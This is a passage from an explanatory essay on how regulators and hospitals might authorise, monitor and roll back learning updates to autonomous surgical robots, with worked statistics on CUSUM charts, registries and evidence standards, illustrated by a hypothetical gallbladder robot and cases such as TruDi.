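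The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the agency issued it on 18 August 2025 to replace a 2024 edition with the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the new edition keeps the three-part plan and its main limits. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally.

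The table shows what the three parts might contain if the maker of the gallbladder robot planned to improve how well the robot recognises the cystic duct in patients with a lot of abdominal fat. The figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Purpose | For the gallbladder robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | States what will change and by how much | Correct labels in these patients rise from 92% to at least 96%; the rule for when to clip stays the same |
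| Modification protocol | Sets out the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Retrain on new recordings, then test on sealed recordings from other hospitals |
| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together | Surgeons may check the labels less carefully as they improve |

The FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of changes, each specific and verifiable. "Improve the robot's surgical judgement" would be neither. The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against bio-creep, the gradual loss of performance over a series of updates. If a version misses its pass mark and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must not release that version.

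A plan must also keep the device within its intended use and generally within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). If the FDA had authorised the robot only for uninflamed gallbladders, the maker could not use a plan to extend it to inflamed ones.

A plan must state whether updates will be manual or automatic. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for how far they can go. For the gallbladder robot, a sensible guardrail would let automatic updates adjust how the robot steers the camera but not when it clips or cuts. The company would still have to test each update to confirm that the timing of clips and cuts had not changed.

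A plan can also allow different updates at different hospitals, but this would be a poor choice for any update that might affect bile duct injuries. If a local version doubled the risk, a hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would still have about a 40% chance of seeing at most one injury that year.

In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks makers how, after release, they will track adverse events for each update, notice worse results in particular groups of patients, and respond if a new version does more harm than its predecessors. It also asks whether they have criteria for rolling back to an earlier version. Brown and Szewczyk list roll-back criteria among the update procedures in the August edition too. The FDA sets no general threshold, so the maker has to propose how many injuries would trigger a roll-back, which is difficult with an injury this rare.

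### The ventilator example

One of the guidance's six hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. In the 2024 edition, the FDA supposes that the maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition when it first applied. The maker plans to retrain the software for these patients at individual hospitals, so that the volume of air per breath and per minute varies less around the target.

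In the first version of the story, the maker collects new data, retrains the software and tests it as the protocol prescribes. The tests cover patients' outcomes and the adverse events that wrong settings could cause, with pass marks fixed in advance. The software passes, and the maker installs it only at the hospitals concerned and updates the instructions, without needing a new submission.

In the second version, the maker retrains the software for the same purpose but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The plan included the retraining, but the maker did not carry it out as agreed, so the change needs a new submission.

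The gallbladder robot's maker could easily end up in the second situation. Suppose its protocol required three surgeons to agree on which tube in each recording was the cystic duct, but the company could find only one surgeon. The new labels might be just as accurate, but the company would not have checked them in the way the FDA had agreed to.

The ventilator example is a less reassuring precedent for a robot that acts by itself. A clinician can reject a recommended ventilator setting or correct it a few minutes later, but a surgeon can't correct a cut duct in the same way.

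### Could a plan cover a technique the robot has yet to discover?

Another of the hypothetical examples nearly answers this question. Software in an intensive-care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not include this ability or any way to test it, so the FDA would require a new submission before the maker could add prediction to the device's indications. By the same reasoning, if a robot discovered the early cut while its maker was retraining it to grip better, the cut would be outside the robot's plan.

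A reviewer should worry that the robot's maker might report only that operations had become shorter, without mentioning the early cut. The alarm's maker, by contrast, wanted to advertise what its software had learned.

The robot's maker could even cite the text to defend this. Plans may include retraining to improve measured performance, and nobody expects the maker of scan-reading software to predict which features of an image the next version will rely on. The robot's maker could write a plan to "shorten operations by 10% without increasing bile duct injuries" and treat the early cut as just the way the policy met that goal.

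That argument fails at the impact assessment. A program that marks tumours on scans can miss a tumour or mark healthy tissue, whichever features it uses, so its maker can list the risks in advance. A new surgical technique can injure patients in ways nobody thought to measure, as the ROBODOC hip robot seems to have done. The FDA has to be satisfied about the safety and effectiveness of each change before it authorises the plan, and a maker can't assess the risks of a technique that nobody has identified yet.

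The protocol has to show that an update preserves the specifications it was not meant to change, but a careless submission could still omit specifications that matter. The early cut would fail this check if the original submission specified that the robot completes the critical view before clipping, but it might pass if the submission specified only operating time and accuracy on recordings. The FDA should therefore ask makers of such robots to specify the technique itself, including what must be done before any irreversible step.

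A plan could reasonably allow some unforeseen adjustments. If patient trials had shown good results whenever the robot cleared between 80% and 100% of the usual space, the FDA could authorise updates that stayed within that range without knowing which value the next version would use. A version that cleared only 50% would be outside the plan.

An early cut that the maker had already planned would be easier to describe, and the protocol could even include the non-inferiority trial and its margin. But the FDA would be agreeing, years ahead, to a release based on results it had not seen, when the possible harm is severe and permanent. The FDA can refuse to include a change in a plan, and here it probably should. The company can submit the trial results when it has them.

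### When a study needs an exemption

The company first has to run that trial. In the United States, it may need an investigational device exemption (IDE), which allows it to use a device in a clinical study before the FDA has cleared or approved the device for sale. If the study poses a significant risk (broadly, one that could seriously harm a participant's health), both the FDA and an ethics committee must approve it. Lower-risk studies need only the committee's approval, but the company must still follow basic rules on matters such as consent and monitoring.

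Testing the gallbladder robot on archived video would not treat anyone, so it should not need FDA approval, although rules on consent and ethical review may still apply. A silent test during real operations would probably count as low-risk if the surgeon never saw the output. The first operation in which the robot placed a clip would be a significant-risk study, because a clip on the wrong duct can cause lasting damage.

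Some studies of cleared devices need no IDE if they stay within the cleared indications. The company should not be able to use this exception by arguing that the robot is already cleared for removing gallbladders and that the early cut is just another way to do it. A version that differs enough to need a new submission is no longer the device the FDA cleared.

The exemption rules also limit how software can change during a trial. In an IDE study, a company can make small developmental changes that do not significantly alter the device's design or basic operation, as long as it notifies the FDA within five days. Larger changes generally need approval first. An investigator could therefore correct a minor camera fault quickly, but if a tracker trial introduced a new clipping policy every few months, each one would need approval first.

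### The European Union

A surgical robot sold in the European Union has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and will later also have to comply with the AI Act. Under the MDR, all but the lowest-risk devices are assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The maker has to submit substantial changes to that body. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The gallbladder robot's policy would count as high-risk. The notified body would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR procedure, so the maker would not need a separate assessment.

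Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies with the Act, or one that alters its intended purpose. Systems that continue to learn after release don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance. The provider must describe these changes, and how the system will continue to comply, in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

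This resembles the American plan, though with less detail about its contents, and it treats an undiscovered technique similarly. If the robot learned to cut early in its third year on the market, its maker could not have determined that change at the first assessment. A maker might describe the change in general terms, such as "optimises the sequence of dissection", but it is uncertain how general a description a notified body would accept. Even a change that qualified for the exception might need review under the MDR if it affected the device's safety or performance.

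The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Until then, the MDR alone governs updates to a surgical robot. Robots already on the market on that date will generally come under the rules only after a significant change in design, so releasing the early cut could bring an older robot under the Act.

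Article 43(4) may never have much effect on surgery. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most high-risk requirements would then not apply to them directly, and device law would largely govern the matter.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill. In Great Britain, surgical robots come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

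The MHRA has supported predetermined plans but has no detailed legal scheme for them like the American one. In October 2023 it published five non-binding guiding principles jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the whole life of the product. The agency also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to find out how to test and regulate medical AI. In September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on new rules.

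Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. For a robot sold on that basis, a European notified body would in practice make the decision about the early cut.

### What American surgeons have proposed

In a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Guzman and colleagues start from the premise that surgical software guides actions that can't be undone, often with no time for anyone to check a recommendation. They propose three tiers of regulation.

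| Tier | Technology | Evidence before release | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Planning and analysis without guidance during surgery | Usability and basic security tests | Adverse events; annual summaries |
| Moderate | Real-time guidance with the surgeon in control | Clinical studies at several hospitals; results no worse than standard care | Quarterly reports; thresholds for recall |
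| High | Systems that can start an irreversible action themselves | Multi-phase trials, including randomised ones; analysis of failures | Monthly reports; compulsory registry; automatic shutdown triggers |

They recommend considering change control plans at every tier. They also want professional societies to help choose measures that matter to patients. They suggest adapting CORE-MD, a European scoring system that bases the amount of evidence needed on how well the makers have validated the AI and what clinicians will use its output for.

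The proposal would rightly require randomised trials of the gallbladder robot, but its tiers need clearer boundaries. The moderate tier includes "semi-autonomous instruments that require human oversight", while the high tier includes semi-autonomous surgical systems. A company could claim the lower tier by pointing to the supervising surgeon. The coloured overlay is equally hard to classify, because real-time guidance is in the moderate tier and AI navigation around critical anatomy is in the high tier. Versius and MIRA are in the high tier even though surgeons control both.

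Automatic shutdown also needs a narrower definition, because stopping mid-step can be dangerous. A shutdown should let the robot reach a tested stopping point and hand over to the surgeon, then block that software version from starting another operation. The white paper gives the deadline for reporting a critical incident as "X hours", so regulators would still have to set the number.

### Too loose or too slow

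Critics who find the rules too loose can point to the 510(k), which allows technical tests to replace results from patients. Guzman and colleagues add that regulators rely on benchmarks with little proven connection to outcomes, give too little guidance on detecting declining performance, and leave responsibilities unclear when one company makes the robot and another the software. Another concern is that under a change control plan, the maker tests each update and decides whether it has passed, and the FDA does not intend to review those updates again when it considers a later submission.

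The opposite complaint is that patients are harmed while a good update waits. Guzman and colleagues warn of bottlenecks if manufacturers lack well-designed plans. Suppose surgeons use the gallbladder robot for 40,000 operations a year, with an injury rate of 0.3%, and the company has a fix that would halve that rate. A three-month delay would lead to about 15 avoidable injuries. But if the company was wrong and the update doubled the rate, releasing it three months early would cause about 30 extra injuries.

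Regulatory review accounts for only part of the delay. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review time, whereas a trial large enough to judge the early cut would take years. Faster review would help with a correction to the duct labels, which the maker can test on thousands of recordings in a few weeks. A plan is also well suited to that kind of change. Faster review would do little to shorten the wait for a deviation from established technique, because most of that wait is spent finding out whether patients are safe.

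Regulators can therefore handle corrections faster without lowering the standard for new techniques. If version 5 turns out to have a fault and the fix needs review, the maker may be able to protect patients in the meantime by returning every robot to version 4, as long as version 4 doesn't have the same fault and the robots can still run it.

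## How should outcomes be monitored after release?

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses, which lie close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. The system had been on the American market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that its software would use machine learning. The new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and works out the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. The surgeon still does the whole operation, so TruDi is more like the overlay that colours the cystic duct than like the gallbladder robot.

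Reuters investigated TruDi's record before and after the change in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), reprinted by Tuoi Tre News. Before the change, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward, it received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one report, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after injury to a major artery.

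Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One alleges that the product was "arguably safer before" the company added AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" connecting TruDi or its AI with any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. Both cases were still open in February 2026. *Incident 1528* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry created in June about one of the cases, lists no ruling.

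### What the reports can't show

Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year before the change to about 25 a year after it. Wider use could explain the increase, but nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons had used TruDi in a total of 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it, the rate would be one report per 500 operations in both periods.

The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. The people who file them may not know what went wrong. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

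A wrong position on the screen can also have causes other than AI. The FDA was already warning about accuracy errors in surgical navigation systems in June 2017, in a notice reprinted in MedWrench's *FDA Alerts*. TruDi has had at least two recalls for accuracy since then. The first, in September 2023, followed an update to software version 2.3.1, which showed the tip of one instrument, a curette, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. The second began in October 2025 and covered 1,198 adapters. According to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), the system might not meet its accuracy specification when certain revisions of two hardware parts were used together.

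The 2023 recall supports the claim that a software change made TruDi less accurate more strongly than the count of reports does, because it identifies a version and a specific fault. It doesn't show that the fault injured anyone or that machine learning was responsible. An investigator would need to know the software version and hardware revisions for each report to separate the possible causes.

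There is also no clinical trial to rely on. The FDA cleared a later version of TruDi using bench tests, which showed an average location error of 0.55 mm, and no clinical data, according to a copy of the agency's summary published by Innolitics.

Voluntary reports are still worth collecting, because one detailed account can reveal a fault nobody had imagined. But they would be a poor way to detect harm from the gallbladder robot's early cut. Bile duct injury is a familiar complication, so a surgeon who saw one after a robotic operation might have no reason to suspect the software.

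### Counting every operation

Active monitoring starts from a list of all the operations, including those that went well. A robot's maker can often supply that list. The maker of the Versius robot keeps a registry of every case, and Jaffer and colleagues used it to find all 70 urological operations done with the robot at British hospitals. They asked the five hospitals for the clinical details. Seventy cases are too few to reveal much about rare harms, but the complete list did allow the researchers to calculate rates.

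Monitoring also has to detect a rise in the rate of harm quickly. Yearly totals are slow, and someone who retests the results after every patient will eventually find a "significant" rise by chance. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart deals with both problems by keeping a running total of the evidence and signalling when it reaches a set threshold. The method came from factories, and its early use in surgery followed an excess of deaths in a series of heart operations on newborn babies. The chart would have revealed the problem sooner, according to an analysis cited in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*.

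Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the method to patients with different risks. Let *p* be the patient's expected risk of a bad outcome, estimated before the operation. The odds are then *p*/(1 − *p*). If the true odds are *R* times higher, the risk becomes

*Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

A bad outcome is therefore *R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*) times as likely under the raised risk as under the expected one, and a good outcome is 1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*) times as likely. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that can be added up. Each patient adds

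*W* = *y* ln(*R*) − ln(1 − *p* + *Rp*),

where *y* is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a good one. If this would take the total below zero, the analyst resets it to zero.

With *R* = 2, the chart tests for a doubling of the odds. If *p* is 2%, a bad outcome adds 0.673 and a good one subtracts 0.0198, so it takes 34 good outcomes to cancel one bad one. If *p* is 0.3%, the rate of bile duct injury used in earlier examples, it takes about 230. The total is reset at zero because a long run of good results would otherwise offset later bad ones. Without the reset, 1,000 operations without an injury would bring the total to −3, and the next four injuries would not bring it back to zero.

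Risk adjustment also gives less weight to the death of a patient who was already likely to die. In Steiner and colleagues' heart surgery data, a death in the lowest risk group added 0.67, while the death of a patient at much higher risk added 0.26.

### False alarms and delay

A low threshold detects a real rise sooner but gives more false alarms. Steiner and colleagues used a threshold of 4.5 at a heart centre where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. If that death rate stayed the same, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or once in nine years at that centre.

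Bile duct injuries are much rarer, so the same threshold gives different results. The table shows approximate averages for a chart designed to detect a doubling of the expected injury rate of 0.3%. The times assume that surgeons use the gallbladder robot for 40,000 operations a year and that every injury is known immediately.

| Threshold | Operations between false alarms | Operations before a real doubling is detected | Extra injuries by then |
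|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23,000 (7 months) | 2,000 (18 days) | 6 |
| 4.5 | 117,000 (3 years) | 3,200 (1 month) | 10 |
| 6 | 540,000 (14 years) | 4,500 (6 weeks) | 14 |

A month is fast for a harm that would take a trial of thousands of patients to detect, but detecting it that quickly depends on pooling data across hospitals. A single hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would need about 11 years to reach 3,200 operations.

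The chart depends on an accurate estimate of the expected risk. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows that errors in this estimate substantially change how often a chart gives false alarms, even when the estimate comes from 1,000 past cases. The problem is worse when injuries are rare. If a company found 30 injuries in 10,000 past operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20% to 0.43%. At 0.43%, a chart set for 0.3% with a threshold of 4.5 would give a false alarm roughly every 11,000 operations instead of every 117,000. At 0.20%, the chart would be slow to detect a doubling of the true rate.

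Analysts should keep the chart's baseline, the expected risk, fixed at the performance of the version that passed the trial. Steiner and colleagues warn that a chart can miss a gradual decline if analysts update its baseline as new results arrive. With regular software updates, bio-creep could then go unnoticed. If results clearly improve, analysts can lower the expected risk, which makes the chart more sensitive to any later decline.

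Other charts are easier to read than the risk-adjusted CUSUM, and hospitals often use one that plots the gap between expected and actual deaths. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner found that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better in simulations.

### A registry that found a worse device

The best demonstration that this kind of monitoring works at scale comes from cardiology. Doctors often reach the heart through an artery in the groin, and afterwards may seal the hole with a closure device. Earlier studies had raised suspicions about one such device, Mynx. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) tested whether automated software called DELTA could detect the problem in a national registry that already collected patients' results. The registry covered about 1,800 hospitals, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

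In the main analysis, the software compared 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices. Vascular complications, such as bleeding at the site, occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others. The first alert came after three quarterly data uploads, and the researchers later confirmed the finding in a separate group of about 49,000 patients.

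The difference of four complications per 1,000 patients is close to the three per 1,000 that a doubling of bile duct injuries would add, so a registry can evidently detect harms of that size. But three conditions helped DELTA. The researchers already knew which device to watch. Vascular complications usually appear before the patient goes home, so hospitals are likely to record them. Doctors were also still using other closure devices on many similar patients, so there was always a current comparison group.

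An alert also doesn't show what caused the problem. In an earlier test of DELTA at five hospitals, patients with a different closure device had about twice as many vascular complications as similar patients. Most of the excess came from one hospital, which suggests a problem with how doctors there used the device. Patients' results should therefore be charted for each hospital separately as well as for all hospitals together, although the separate charts will be slow to reveal a problem.

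### What to record for each operation

The gallbladder robot's log would supply the software version, its settings and every confirmation and takeover. The registry has to add the hardware revisions, the patient's condition before surgery and any injury afterwards. The FDA requires most devices to carry a unique identifier, which it says helps analysts find problem devices faster (FDA, 2025). A registry would have to list the software version separately from that identifier, as the TruDi recall notice does.

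The registry should record how much of the space the robot cleared before the first clip, as well as the version, because one version can do different things in different patients. If injuries rise, analysts can then check whether they are linked to the early cut or to something else that changed in the same release. For the coloured overlay, they would need to measure how much the surgeon dissected.

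Hospitals should record each operation under the AI version that started it and note whether a surgeon took over. If they listed the operations that surgeons took over as ordinary manual ones, the robot's record could look better than it should. Trainee surgeons at Steiner and colleagues' heart centre benefited from a similar practice. They had a death rate of only 2.5%, partly because they treated easier patients, but if a trainee ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record.

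The expected risk also has to come from someone with no stake in the result. Steiner and colleagues point out that surgeons who exaggerate a patient's risk beforehand, knowingly or not, will always seem to do better than predicted. A robot could produce the same distortion. If a new version labelled more gallbladders as difficult, expected risks would rise and the chart would become less sensitive. It is safer to estimate risk from scans and blood tests taken before the operation, using a method that stays the same across versions.

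### Outcomes that arrive late

A standard chart counts a bad outcome only if it happens within a set number of days. With a 30-day limit, hospitals can't enter a good result until the 30 days have passed. If they enter every result at that point, the chart runs a month late. At 40,000 operations a year, a robot that had doubled the injury rate would cause about ten extra injuries during that delay. A bile duct can also narrow months or years after an unnoticed injury, and a 30-day chart would miss that case.

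A one-year limit would catch more of these patients but delay the results by a year. By then, a company that releases a version every five months would have released two newer ones. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes charts that use the time until each outcome instead of a fixed limit. They can count an injury on the day someone discovers it, and patients count towards the expected total for as long as hospitals follow them. The gallbladder registry could use this type of chart for late narrowing and a 30-day chart for leaks and obvious injuries.

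Late results are still useful after a version has been replaced. If patients treated with version 3 begin to develop narrowed ducts two years later, and version 7 clips in the same way, the company has reason to act before version 7's patients fall ill. It can do this only if it has kept following the earlier patients and knows which features the two versions share.

### When to stop, and what to go back to

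The company should decide how it will respond to each signal before it releases the software. Otherwise it will have to interpret a month of poor outcomes while its revenue depends on the conclusion. The FDA already asks makers about their criteria for rolling back.

The CUSUM chart is meant to detect a rise in harm that no single case would reveal, but it is too slow for some faults. If a log shows that the robot labelled the main bile duct as the cystic duct and requested permission to clip it, the company should suspend that version after one case, even if the surgeon refused and the patient is unharmed.

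The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does. For the early cut, it does very little, because the robots can go back to full dissection while the company investigates. If full dissection adds ten minutes to each operation, a month of using it unnecessarily would add about 550 hours of operating time across 3,300 patients. An unnoticed doubling of the bile duct injury rate would cause about ten extra injuries in the same period. On these figures, the company should return to full dissection at the threshold of 3 and accept a false alarm every seven months or so. A higher threshold makes sense when the older version has known dangers.

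Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the cases behind the signal. The patients may have had risks that the model left out, or the problem may have been their care before or after the operation. To examine the robot's role, the assessor would also need its logs and a way to replay the cases on both versions.

In the 2023 TruDi recall, Acclarent mailed notices asking customers to stop using the curette with the navigation system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The notice did not tell them to go back to an earlier version. Hospitals could keep using the rest of the system, but until the correction arrived, someone at each hospital had to read the notice and keep the curette from being used with it. The maker of a connected robot could block the faulty version directly, once any operation in progress had finished.

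A roll-back needs preparation. The maker has to keep testing the older version on current hardware, since the 2025 recall shows that accuracy can depend on the combination of parts. Surgical teams have to know that the robot will behave differently the morning after a roll-back. Hospitals should also contact patients who recently had surgery with the faulty version, because some may have an undetected leak. They can do this only if the registry recorded which version was used in each operation.

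Monitoring should be closest just after a release. Reuters cites a review of 182 recalls involving 60 AI devices, in which 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

### When nobody is left to compare with

If the early cut succeeds, hospitals may adopt it everywhere within a few years. They could still use the CUSUM chart, but its expected risk would come from patients treated before the change. If scans improved and hospitals found twice as many small bile leaks, the chart would signal even if the robot were operating exactly as before. If patients were healthier than those treated earlier, the chart could also fail to signal a real rise in harm.

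The company could keep a comparison group by having the robot complete the full dissection in a random 10% of operations, or about 4,000 of the 40,000 performed each year. After a year, comparing the groups would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. This is far slower than the chart, but it doesn't depend on an old baseline, so it can show whether an alarm reflects a change in the patients or a fault in the technique. The comparison group would be easy to justify if the trial had shown only that the early cut was faster and not much worse. If the trial had shown fewer injuries, keeping patients on the older technique would be hard to defend, and hospitals could instead introduce each later change at different, randomly chosen times.

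A comparison with human surgeons may also become unreliable because surgeons may lose the skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

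The study did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI, and critics have offered other explanations for its result. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not correct. Three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill, although it may be long enough to lose a habit of searching carefully. The study gives good reason to measure deskilling but doesn't establish how large or lasting it is.

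If the effect is real, it biases later comparisons in favour of AI. Comparing examinations with and without AI only after its introduction would measure it against doctors whose unaided performance had already fallen. Likewise, if surgeons rarely complete the critical view by hand, their injury rate may rise, which would make the robot look safer each year even if its own injury rate stayed the same.

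Patients whose operations the robot hands back to a surgeon would suffer most, because a surgeon who had done few full dissections for years would be taking on the hardest cases. Keeping 10% of operations on the older version of the software would not maintain surgeons' skills, because the robot would still do the dissecting. Surgeons need to do a regular share of operations themselves, including easy ones, and hospitals should record those results too. No study seems to have measured how many a surgeon needs. Until one does, hospitals could set a minimum and raise it if the injury rate in these operations, or the time surgeons take to obtain the critical view, starts to rise.

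## When is the evidence strong enough to override a convention, and who decides?

Suppose the trial found that the gallbladder robot's early cut saved ten minutes per operation. Bile duct injuries were about equally common in the two groups, but the confidence interval allows for two extra injuries per 1,000 operations. Surgeons who accept these figures could still disagree about whether the robot should cut early in every patient, because they may hold a new technique to different standards.

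A harmless change, by comparison, would be a software update after which the robot brings the clip applier in at a slightly different angle but leaves the same clips in the same places.

### Four standards

Under the strictest standard, a new technique replaces the old one only after a randomised trial has shown better results on the outcome that matters to patients. The best argument for this standard is that software can generate many ideas, most of them useless. Requiring proof of improvement each time also stops a maker from letting quality slip through a series of small losses. But the early cut would pass only if it prevented injuries, and showing that it halved them would take about 31,400 patients. The new angle would fail because no trial would find a difference. The same standard would have kept the radical mastectomy in use, because survival after the smaller operation was about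 the same, even though it did much less damage.

The smaller operation could have met a standard of non-inferiority plus some other benefit, where non-inferiority means results no worse than the established technique's by more than a set margin. This standard suits changes that make an operation shorter or gentler without improving its main result. The early cut passes if the margin is three extra injuries per 1,000 operations and fails if it is one, so the result depends on who sets the margin. The new angle would need a trial just as large, which nobody would run for a change that can't plausibly hurt anyone.

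A graded standard avoids that waste by requiring stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe or permanent, and when the change is further from the convention. Distance matters because old records and simulators contain few examples of unfamiliar techniques, so they give less warning of the harms. The maker could release the new angle after bench tests and a check that the clips still land in the right places, while the early cut would need a large trial with a tight margin. The weakness is that somebody has to grade the change before seeing any results. Many surgeons would probably have called a 5 mm change in stitch spacing minor, yet it changed the hernia rate by eight percentage points in the STITCH trial.

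The most permissive standard is to adopt whichever technique has the higher expected benefit on present evidence, even without a trial. Its supporters can fairly argue that an injury from an outdated technique hurts a patient as much as an injury from a new one. The other standards give more weight to injuries from new techniques.

### The expected-benefit rule in numbers

Let *p* be the probability that a change is better than the convention. Let *B* be the number of complications it spares per 100 patients if it is better, and *H* the number it adds if it is worse. The expected benefit is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when

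*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a good change prevents one complication per 100 patients and a bad one adds three, the probability that the change is good must exceed 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, for adopting it to reduce complications on average. At 80%, adopting it would prevent an average of 0.2 complications per 100 patients, while at 70% it would add 0.2.

For the new angle, *H* is close to zero, so almost any reason to prefer it is enough. The early cut is harder to judge because its benefit is measured in minutes and its possible harm in injuries. Over 1,000 operations it saves about 167 hours. Suppose it either leaves the injury rate unchanged or doubles it, adding three injuries. If one injury counts as much as 100 hours of operating time, the rule favours the early cut when the probability that it is safe is above 44%. If an injury counts as much as 1,000 hours, that probability must be above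 94%. A hospital manager with a long waiting list and a patient about to have the operation might weigh injuries against time very differently, and no trial can determine which weighting is right.

### What a trial adds, and what waiting costs

The change in the earlier example had a 75% bar. If experts put the probability that it is better at 60%, adopting it now would add an average of 0.6 complications per 100 patients, so the rule favours keeping the convention. A trial with 80% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate could change that decision. A positive result would raise the probability to about 98%, well above the bar, and a negative one would lower it to about 24%.

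If the trial takes five years and surgeons do 40,000 of these operations a year, 200,000 patients will have the old technique in the meantime. Waiting causes 2,000 complications among them if the change is better and prevents 6,000 if it is worse. With a 60% chance that it is better and a 40% chance that it is worse, waiting causes an expected 1,200 complications and prevents an expected 2,400, so it is the better choice. There is still a 60% chance that critics will later be right to say that the delay caused 2,000 complications.

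If the probability is already 90%, however, adopting the change immediately would prevent an average of 240 complications a year. Waiting for the trial would raise that to 285 a year afterwards, because surgeons would return to the convention if the result were negative. But the five-year wait would lead to 1,200 more complications than immediate adoption, and preventing an extra 45 a year would take about 27 years to make up for them. The software would be obsolete long before then. It is therefore better to release the change and keep a randomised comparison group, so that the evidence continues to build.

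Few of the changes a robot proposes should start with a probability of 90%, or even 60%, because a search produces so many candidates. Experts are also likely to underestimate *H*, because it includes harms nobody anticipated, like the torn tendons in the ROBODOC trial.

Monitoring can lower *H*. If a bad change would stay in use for only a tenth as long as a good one, its total harm is a tenth as large, and the bar falls from 75% to about 23%. This is a strong argument for releasing some changes early, but it applies only to harms that appear quickly and that hospitals already count, so it doesn't cover a duct that narrows two years later.

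### Is the convention getting special treatment?

Someone who demands a trial of 10,400 patients before allowing the early cut may simply prefer what surgeons already do. If the convention were reversed, so that surgeons had always cut early and a robot began to complete the full dissection, the robot's operations would take ten minutes longer, and no large trial would have shown that they were safer. Demanding a large trial before that switch too would be consistent. Someone who would accept the fuller dissection on the anatomical argument alone can reasonably rely on that argument, but should say so rather than appeal to tradition.

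A common reply to the charge of status quo bias is that a machine repeats an error at every site at once. If a shortcut adds three injuries per 1,000 operations, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year will cause about one extra injury every three years, and a robot used for 40,000 operations a year will cause 120 extra injuries each year.

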